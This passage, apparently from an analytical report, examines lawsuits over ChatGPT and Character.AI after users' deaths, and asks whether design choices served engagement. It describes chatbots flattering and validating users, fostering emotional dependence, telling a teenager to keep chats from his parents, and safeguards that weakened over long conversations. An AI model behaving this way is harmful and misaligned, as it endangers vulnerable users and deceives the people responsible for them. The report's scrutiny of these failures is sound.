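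The Raines' lawyers also allege that each of Adam's messages supplied data to OpenAI's systems. Garcia's lawyers made a similar argument about Character.AI. Heavy use could be valuable to developers because it produces conversation data, but the value of more messages from one teenager is hard to estimate, and the Raines' lawyers don't offer an estimate.

Advertising changes this calculation, because longer conversations give a company more chances to show adverts. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT early in 2026, after Adam's death and the deaths in the suits filed in November 2025, so it can't have earned advertising income directly from keeping those users online. But a company preparing to sell adverts might want people to get into the habit of using its product daily beforehand, so any advertising plans OpenAI made before April 2025 would be relevant.

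### OpenAI's stated aims and its targets

OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) on the same day that Turley announced the 700 million users. The company wrote that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks and that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked". It also wrote that it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. The two statements are compatible, and both fit a business that sells flat-rate subscriptions.

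Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. He said this was controversial among colleagues who thought impressive research mattered more than usage. OpenAI had therefore been measuring repeat use for about two years when Adam died, which is normal for a company that sells software.

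There is better evidence that people at OpenAI knew about the danger. In 2020 the company supplied its language model to Replika, an app for making chatbot friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff then argued in memos and on Slack about emotional manipulation. Krueger told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

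Some of her colleagues had argued that adults should be free to use such companions as they liked. In October 2025, Sam Altman made a similar case for serving people's expressed wishes, writing that a coming version of ChatGPT could act like a friend, "but only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing". The Raines' lawyers quote this post as evidence that OpenAI still put engagement before safety. Taken at face value, the post supports the over-serving reading, since Altman treats a user's request as reason enough for the behaviour.

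In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure so far and that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by year's end.

This is the clearest usage target in public reporting on OpenAI, and it weakens Altman's denial. Turley apparently saw that people liked the safer product less, and the company set a goal of bringing more of them back each day. But the reporters don't describe a proposal to weaken safeguards, and OpenAI could have pursued the goal with faster replies or new features. The target came six months after Adam died. It could have influenced the product before Austin Gordon, Bowen Wan and Mathias Habib died, though nothing public connects it to their conversations.

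A document from before Adam's death would be more useful for his case. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* mentions one, a leaked strategy paper from early January 2025 on ChatGPT's positioning. But a plan for how to present a product to the market doesn't necessarily show that OpenAI chose between users' welfare and getting them to come back.

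### What discovery and the inquiries have made public

As of early December 2026, the death cases appear to have produced no public internal document about OpenAI's engagement aims. One reason is that the coordinated California suits were paused. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that the pause was to last until a trial judge took over. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the federal suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate was free to continue, so the estate's lawyers may obtain records first.

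Internal records that lawyers obtain could go under seal, as the Raine chat transcripts did. Companies usually argue that their test results and product plans are trade secrets. Lawyers might therefore learn a company's motive long before the public does.

After the Character.AI settlements, the families could no longer demand the company's records. Kentucky may be able to, because it sued Character Technologies in 2026 over the app's human-like design. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot.

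The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. These questions directly concern the business motive, but the agency doesn't have to publish the answers. The orders also don't accuse the companies of wrongdoing.

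State attorneys general asked for similar records in June 2026. Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that New York's attorney general subpoenaed documents on how OpenAI maintains engagement and encourages continued use. The subpoena also covers advertising, sycophancy and the treatment of minors. eWeek notes that a subpoena is only a request for documents. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

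Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued it over its move away from being a nonprofit. The Independent's *Judge indicates Elon Musk's fraud lawsuit against OpenAI will head to trial* quotes a 2017 diary entry in which Greg Brockman, another founder, considered switching to a for-profit company and wrote that "making the money for us sounds great and all". The judge cited the diary among her reasons for sending the case to trial. The entry is direct evidence that one founder was thinking about money, but he wrote it five years before ChatGPT existed, and it isn't about how long people use a chatbot.

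### The state suits of October 2026

The eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 make broader claims about motive than the families do. They accuse the company of undermining safety in pursuit of profit, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that they also accuse it of designing ChatGPT to encourage emotional dependence. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends. This alleged behavior resembles the replies in Adam's case that are hardest to explain as over-serving.

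Bernard and Hendrix found that the states behind the eight complaints coordinated, used the same outside lawyers and filed large passages of identical text. The complaints therefore don't amount to eight separate investigations. Bernard and Hendrix describe the engagement claim as highly reminiscent of earlier suits against social media companies. The claim rests on ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of emotion, but describing these behaviours in another complaint doesn't show why OpenAI allowed them.

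The states also rely on whistleblowers who say OpenAI should have known about the dangers and failed to deal with them. The Florida Attorney General's Office had made a similar accusation in June, alleging in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that the company suppressed internal safety warnings. These warnings would support the engagement reading if they were about dependency and managers rejected them because a fix would reduce use. Warnings about rushed testing would instead support the claim that OpenAI moved too fast.

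The states can win without settling that question. According to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), they claim that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed vulnerable users to serious risks. A company can mislead customers about a danger it never meant to create. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that no court has established the allegations.

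One of the remedies could still bring out evidence about motive. The states want to recover the profits they say OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. To calculate that sum, they would need to know how much such users, including free users, were worth to the company. Internal estimates of that value, if OpenAI made any, would show how much it expected to gain from a teenager who kept coming back.

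OpenAI responded that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to do so. Arab News adds that the allegations may all concern events before August 2026, when the company introduced a version for teenagers. The states doubt that this version is any safer. Either way, a later change can't show what OpenAI was aiming for when it designed the version Adam used.

### The social media trial over harm to a minor

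A 2026 California trial shows that a case about engagement can win when jurors see internal company documents. The jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor and awarded millions of dollars in damages. On 9 June the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to Mondaq, she found "substantial evidence that plaintiff was harmed by the design features of Instagram", regardless of the content on the platform. Meta says it expects an appeal court to reverse the ruling.

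The judge separated design from content because US law often protects online platforms from liability for what other people post. That separation is harder to make for a chatbot. OpenAI can switch off memory without choosing different words for the model, just as Instagram's features exist apart from any particular post. But in ChatGPT's request that Adam keep their conversation private, the words are the harm, and they come from a model OpenAI trained. OpenAI may therefore be less able to blame someone else's content, but the families may also find it harder to show that they are suing only over design.

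The verdict also doesn't prove that Meta or YouTube intended to hurt a child, since a company can be liable for a harmful design without that intent. To prove that a chatbot's design served its developer's interest in engagement, an internal record would ideally date from before the death, come from someone with authority over the product, describe a known harm and show that the company accepted that harm to increase use.

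The reported evidence about OpenAI meets only some of these conditions.

| Evidence reported by Hill and Valentino-DeVries | Date | Connection with repeat use | Awareness of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger's tests and the staff debate over Replika | 2020 onwards | She warned about training chatbots to keep people coming back | Yes, including unsafe answers about suicidal thoughts |
| Tracking by an audience measurement firm | From early 2023 | It measured how often people used ChatGPT | None reported |
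| Release of the HH update | Two weeks after Adam died | Test users were more likely to return daily | Staff had objected to its sycophancy |
| "Code Orange" and the linked memo | Six months after Adam died | The goal was 5% more daily users | Turley knew that users were not connecting with the safer version |

The HH decision comes closest, although the reporters don't describe anyone warning managers that users might die. The most important missing records for Adam's case cover GPT-4o's design and early updates, from spring 2024 to April 2025. They would show whether anyone tested how memory or closing questions affected vulnerable users, and what OpenAI did with the results.

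## Crisis detection and the changes made after the deaths

The Raine family's lawyers don't yet have those internal records, but they have published figures from OpenAI's software for detecting self-harm. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, the software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages, and OpenAI never ended a conversation with him. If staff knew about the flags and let the chats continue because they wanted him to keep using ChatGPT, that would be strong evidence that the chatbot was serving OpenAI's interest in engagement.

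### How software scores a message

A moderation classifier is a program, separate from the chatbot, that reads a message or an image and estimates the probability that it belongs to a category such as self-harm or violence. The developer sets a threshold, and the program flags anything that scores above it. OpenAI calls its version the Moderation API and lets outside developers use it too.

A flag has no effect until the developer decides what should happen next. The system could block the chatbot's reply, show a helpline, switch to a more cautious model, alert a parent or pass the chat to a human reviewer, who might call the police. A false alarm does little harm if the user only sees a helpline message, but one that brings the police could be frightening or dangerous.

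Even accurate software produces many false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. According to the complaint, OpenAI's documentation claims up to 99.8% accuracy in detecting self-harm content. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 5 in every 10,000, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the software correctly classified 99.8% of messages with these signs and 99.8% of those without, it would catch nearly all of those 5 but also wrongly flag about 20 of the other 9,995, so about four in five flags would be false.

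One flag is therefore enough reason to show a helpline, but a poor reason to call the police. Repeated flags on one account are much stronger evidence, because random errors would rarely affect the same person repeatedly.

### What the scores for Adam's messages show

The complaint says OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 with a score above 50% and 23 above 90%. The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. More than half of them scored 50% or less, so the threshold was low and some flags may have been mistaken. But even if OpenAI had acted only on scores above 90%, it would have had 23 chances to respond.

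The lawyers say OpenAI's systems tracked all this in real time, but they don't explain how they obtained the scores. They may have run Adam's saved messages through the Moderation API after his death. In that case, the scores would show what OpenAI could have detected, and the family would still have to prove that the company had the same information while he was alive. The lawyers also say in the complaint that OpenAI's technology could look for patterns across whole conversations, which "would have revealed" warning signs. That wording suggests nobody ran such an analysis on Adam's chats.

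His last photograph, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm, although ChatGPT's reply shows that it had identified what was in the picture. OpenAI can't have ignored a warning about this photograph, because its software never produced one. The earlier flags on his text messages need a different explanation.

In August 2025, OpenAI said that a small team reviewed the chats of users who were planning to harm others and could refer imminent threats to the police. The company did not refer self-harm cases, citing the "uniquely private nature" of conversations with ChatGPT. Privacy is a reasonable argument against sending the police to a user's home, but it doesn't explain why a series of flags led to no automatic response. Software can show a helpline or withhold method information without telling anyone what the user wrote.

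OpenAI may never have set up any response to flags on a user's messages. It says its classifiers automatically block replies that break its safety rules, with stronger protection for minors, so its checks on ChatGPT's own replies did trigger a response. It admits that some harmful replies got through, usually because the classifier underestimated their severity. The lack of a response to user flags would fit the complaint, which alleges that OpenAI could have intervened in conversations about suicide but "chose not to deploy" those abilities. The complaint also describes a filter that stopped Adam from generating a picture of a public figure, so OpenAI did use such tools where it considered the risk important.

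A missing connection between the flags and any action explains the public facts better than a decision to keep Adam talking, although that gap could still amount to serious negligence. Wanting longer sessions could explain a refusal to end chats or involve a parent, but not a failure to block information about methods. To prove that motive, the family would need a record of someone proposing to act on the flags and someone else rejecting the idea because use would fall.

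### Safeguards in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might refer someone to a hotline when they first mention suicide, then give a prohibited answer many messages later. OpenAI didn't explain why. One plausible cause is that a model bases each reply on the conversation so far, and months of warm, agreeable messages are unlike the short examples that developers often use in safety training.

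OpenAI said it had "learned over time" about this weakness but gave no date. The lawyers allege that it knew and hid the problem from customers. If OpenAI knew before April 2025, the family would have a stronger claim that the company should have warned parents or fixed the fault, but that knowledge wouldn't show that OpenAI wanted long conversations.

Still, the pursuit of engagement could have contributed indirectly. The lawyers describe a feedback loop in which ChatGPT's design keeps people talking until its safeguards weaken. On that account, OpenAI could have caused harmful replies without wanting them, by encouraging long conversations while its safety training worked best in short ones.

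Elsewhere in the complaint, the lawyers call the weakening of safeguards "a distraction" and say ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. If the full logs confirm this, long conversations can't explain those failures. Either the model was too willing to comply from the start, or OpenAI had never trained it to recognise what he was asking.

The lawyers also rely on test scores that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. The scores give the share of replies that an automatic grader judged not to be unsafe. The lawyers say GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm in OpenAI's single-prompt tests, but 73.5% on self-harm instructions in conversations with several turns. The same figures appear in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published two days before the GPT-5 card.

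| Model | Standard test, self-harm | Harder test, suicidal intent | Harder test, self-harm instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.9% | 73.5% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 86.2% | 90.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.5% | 95.0% | 91.0% |

The lawyers quote the numbers correctly but read too much into the difference. OpenAI writes that the harder test contains longer, less straightforward conversations, and that it designed the test to produce lower scores. Because length and difficulty changed together, GPT-4o's fall of 26.5 percentage points doesn't measure the effect of length alone. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because o4-mini, another OpenAI model, lost only 9.9 points. GPT-4o was unusually poor at withholding self-harm instructions in these conversations.

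These scores show that a perfect score on the older test revealed little about how a model would handle conversations like Adam's. OpenAI says its recent models score so highly on the older test that it no longer gives useful information. The company introduced the harder test after Adam died, so its results don't show what OpenAI knew when it launched GPT-4o.

### What each change limits

Since August 2025, OpenAI and Character Technologies have made several changes that limit obedience to the user, engagement or both.

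| Change | Date | Limits obedience? | Limits engagement? | Known cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminders in ChatGPT | 4 August 2025 | No | Yes, mildly | None published |
| Parental controls in ChatGPT | Autumn 2025 | Yes, if a parent uses them | Possibly | None published |
| Retrained crisis replies | 3 October 2025 | Yes | Partly, by encouraging other relationships | No figure published |
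| Character.AI's end to open-ended chat for minors | November 2025 | Yes | Yes | All such use by minors it identifies |
| Age prediction in ChatGPT | Wider age checks promised for December 2025 | Yes, for minors | Partly | None published |
| Removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 | Yes, by withdrawing a very agreeable model | Yes, for people attached to it | 0.1% of users chose it each day |
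| Safety summaries in ChatGPT | 2026 | Yes | Little | No meaningful user preference either way |

Break reminders are the only change aimed directly at long sessions. OpenAI introduced them three weeks before the Raines sued, so they were not a response to the suit. In the post announcing them, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It described the reminders as gentle, and it hasn't published evidence that they lead people to stop.

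A week after the suit, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* promised parental controls within a month. OpenAI had already said the controls would let parents see more of how their children used ChatGPT and shape that use, so a parent's settings can take priority over a teenager's wishes. The lawyers call the controls superficial because parents must find them and turn them on, and because OpenAI doesn't verify ages. They cite a Washington Post reporter who got around the controls within minutes. A parent who doesn't suspect a problem may never set them up.

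Age prediction addresses part of that weakness by estimating from a person's use whether they are under 18, without relying on the age they give. It might have made little difference to Adam, since ChatGPT's memory had already recorded that he was 16, according to the complaint. ChatGPT lacked the stricter treatment for minors that should have followed. OpenAI says it originally specified "a single ideal model behavior" for all users, and only later added protections for people it knew were minors.

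Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors goes furthest. Users the app identifies as minors can no longer talk a character into harmful role-play or spend hours confiding in it. The company introduced the ban in November 2025, while it was still fighting the families' lawsuits, so it was willing to lose some engagement under legal pressure. The ban doesn't show what the company would have done without that pressure, or what it wanted when Sewell Setzer was using the app.

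### The retrained crisis replies

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, with help from more than 170 mental health clinicians. It estimates that after it introduced the new model and other safeguards, ChatGPT's replies about suicide and self-harm fell short of the company's standards 65% less often in ordinary use. In a separate comparison, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also says its latest models remained more than 95% reliable in a test it built from difficult long conversations.

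OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives before-and-after scores on several of its difficult tests.

| Test | GPT-5 Instant, 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, 3 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |

These scores come from OpenAI's own tests, which it grades automatically against its own policies. Clinicians also disagreed about what a good reply looks like, with pairs of them reaching the same verdict only 71% to 77% of the time.

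One of the gains disappeared in a later test. When OpenAI published scores for its next model, GPT-5.1, it gave the August and October versions the same score for suicidal intent, 89.3%. The score for self-harm instructions still improved, from 85.8% to 94.3%. OpenAI warns in later documents that its scores vary between evaluations, so small differences don't mean much.

The improvement on emotional reliance is the most directly relevant to whether chatbots serve developers' engagement interests. OpenAI taught the model to encourage human relationships when a user says they prefer talking to AI. A developer interested only in retention would have little reason to do this. But OpenAI's sample reply ends by asking what makes talking to ChatGPT feel easier than talking to people, which invites another message. A therapist might ask the same question to understand what keeps someone away from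 other people, so the question doesn't show a commercial motive.

The Raines' lawyers argue that OpenAI still hasn't made the most important change, restoring outright refusals. They cite a September 2025 open letter in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by saying it is not human and directing the user to a trusted person or the 988 line. The clinicians' proposed message is more abrupt than the staged handover that Ni and Yang recommend. Since specialists disagree about how soon a chatbot should step back, OpenAI's decision not to restore refusals is weak evidence that it wants people in crisis to keep talking.

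### Altman's promise to relax the restrictions

On 14 October 2025, eleven days after the update, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would make ChatGPT less restrictive. In his post, which the complaint reproduces in full, he wrote that OpenAI had made the chatbot "pretty restrictive" because of concerns about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without such problems. He said the company could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases because it had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues".

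Altman promised a version of ChatGPT that would behave more the way people had liked GPT-4o behaving, and denied that the aim was "usage-maxxing". He also said that verified adults would be able to get erotica from December, under a principle of treating adult users like adults.

The Raines' lawyers reply that OpenAI never made ChatGPT restrictive and had deliberately removed the rules that once stopped harmful conversations. They also deny that OpenAI had mitigated the danger, because GPT-4o was still available to minors and the company had admitted that its safeguards could fail in ordinary use.

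Their claim that OpenAI never restricted ChatGPT is too strong, given the October update and its measured effects. They have a better case against Altman's claim of success. When OpenAI published its results 13 days later, the new model still fell short in 9% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI had chosen difficult conversations for the test, so the failure rate in ordinary use would be lower.

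Altman promised to give adults a chatbot friend if they ask for one. This works badly for someone in crisis, who may want an attentive friend that doesn't bring up helplines, so the promise depends on OpenAI recognising which users are at risk. OpenAI calls detecting suicidal conversations an ongoing area of research.

OpenAI reportedly set its target for more daily users that same month, but people can also want a friendlier chatbot for their own reasons. OpenAI says that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. That friendliness may have contributed to a higher failure rate on the emotional reliance test, which rose from 1.4% for the October model to 5.5% for GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI doesn't say what caused the change, and the rate was still far below the August model's 31.2% on the same scoring.

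### The removal of GPT-4o

OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but brought it back after paying customers objected. By then it had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognize emotional dependency. It also said that GPT-5 gave more than 25% fewer poor replies in mental health emergencies. Bringing back GPT-4o gave customers what they asked for and helped keep them subscribed, so either over-serving users or serving OpenAI's engagement interests can explain the decision. The decision is more informative than most of the later fixes because OpenAI made it knowing about some of the harm.

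When OpenAI announced the final removal of GPT-4o, it emphasised that newer models had improved and that most people had moved on. But unnamed people briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by To Vima, that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer alternatives. Their account suggests that safety played a larger part than the announcement implied.

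Removing GPT-4o cost OpenAI little. By then, only customers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to choose it from a submenu for every new chat. Fortune estimated that it had 100,000 daily users. If all of them had cancelled $20 subscriptions, OpenAI would have lost about $2 million a month. That estimate may be low, since the Wall Street Journal put the number at possibly hundreds of thousands. Some users were deeply attached to the model, though. One wrote of love that "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it".

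OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o only partially. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, developers could still build on the model through the company's API, and business customers kept it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April 2026. People could therefore still use it through other companies' apps, with whatever safeguards those companies had added.

### What a later fix shows about an earlier motive

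A company facing lawsuits has reason to make its product safer, whatever its motives were when designing it. OpenAI would need to make its chatbot less obedient if it had tried too hard to please users, but scrutiny from judges, customers and regulators would require the same change if it had pursued engagement. Staff may also have learned how to prevent a harm only after seeing it. California law generally bars plaintiffs from using later repairs to prove negligence, partly to avoid discouraging such repairs, although the state's courts have allowed this evidence in strict product liability cases.

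Later fixes are better evidence that earlier improvement was possible than of a company's motives. By its own measurements, OpenAI greatly reduced encouragement of emotional reliance, so it could probably have made some progress earlier. The family would still have to show why it hadn't. OpenAI might not have looked for the problem, or it might have found it and decided that a safer version would lose users.

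Whether a fix would drive users away can help separate those explanations. In 2026 OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which give ChatGPT relevant warning signs from earlier conversations. They address the lawyers' complaint that ChatGPT treated each of Adam's requests as innocent despite what he had already written. OpenAI says the summaries improved safe replies by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without them. If that result is right, fear of losing users would have been a poor reason to delay the feature, and neglect or technical difficulty would explain the delay better.

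The October retraining, however, seems to have made the chatbot less appealing. Nick Turley reportedly told staff that users weren't connecting with the safer chatbot, and Altman acknowledged that restrictions made it less enjoyable. OpenAI may therefore have had a commercial reason not to act sooner, but this would explain its earlier choices only if it expected that reaction before Adam's death. Internal tests from that period could show whether it did, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

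### Whether the changes worked

The dates and models of the conversations are better evidence of whether the changes worked than the number of lawsuits filed in 2026, because families often sue many months after a death. Austin Gordon died in November 2025, after the October update, but a reader would need to know which model wrote the replies his mother quotes. OpenAI says that by late October it had begun moving sensitive chats to safer models, and Gordon's logs could show whether it moved his. Bowen Wan died the day before GPT-4o left ChatGPT, and her case concerns medication, which the retrained suicide replies didn't cover.

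Mathias Habib's death in April 2026 came after both the October retraining and the removal of GPT-4o, so if his logs confirm his family's allegations, those changes failed to protect him. One such failure would show that serious gaps remained, but determining how common they were would require a count of similar conversations with good and bad outcomes.

OpenAI's published scores on its difficult self-harm test have not improved with each new model. The company reports 83.6% for GPT-5.1 Instant, 93.6% for GPT-5.2, 88.4% for GPT-5.3 and 87.8% for GPT-5.5. It runs the test without ChatGPT's extra safeguards, so users may receive safer replies than the scores suggest.

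The tests have improved. Before it launched GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added simulated users who hold extended conversations about self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health. These conversations are closer to how Adam used ChatGPT than single-question tests are. OpenAI still calls it a "difficult, long-term challenge" to recognise danger that becomes clear only over time.

A reply can also pass a safety test without helping anyone. In September 2025, Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably discussed suicide with ChatGPT and still died, according to the *First Amended Complaint*. His estimate doesn't mean that ChatGPT caused those deaths, but OpenAI's test scores can't show whether the number has fallen. Nepal and colleagues found that newer chatbots stopped recommending outside help sooner than older ones. This is another reason to doubt the scores, because a model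 could make that mistake while avoiding every prohibited answer.
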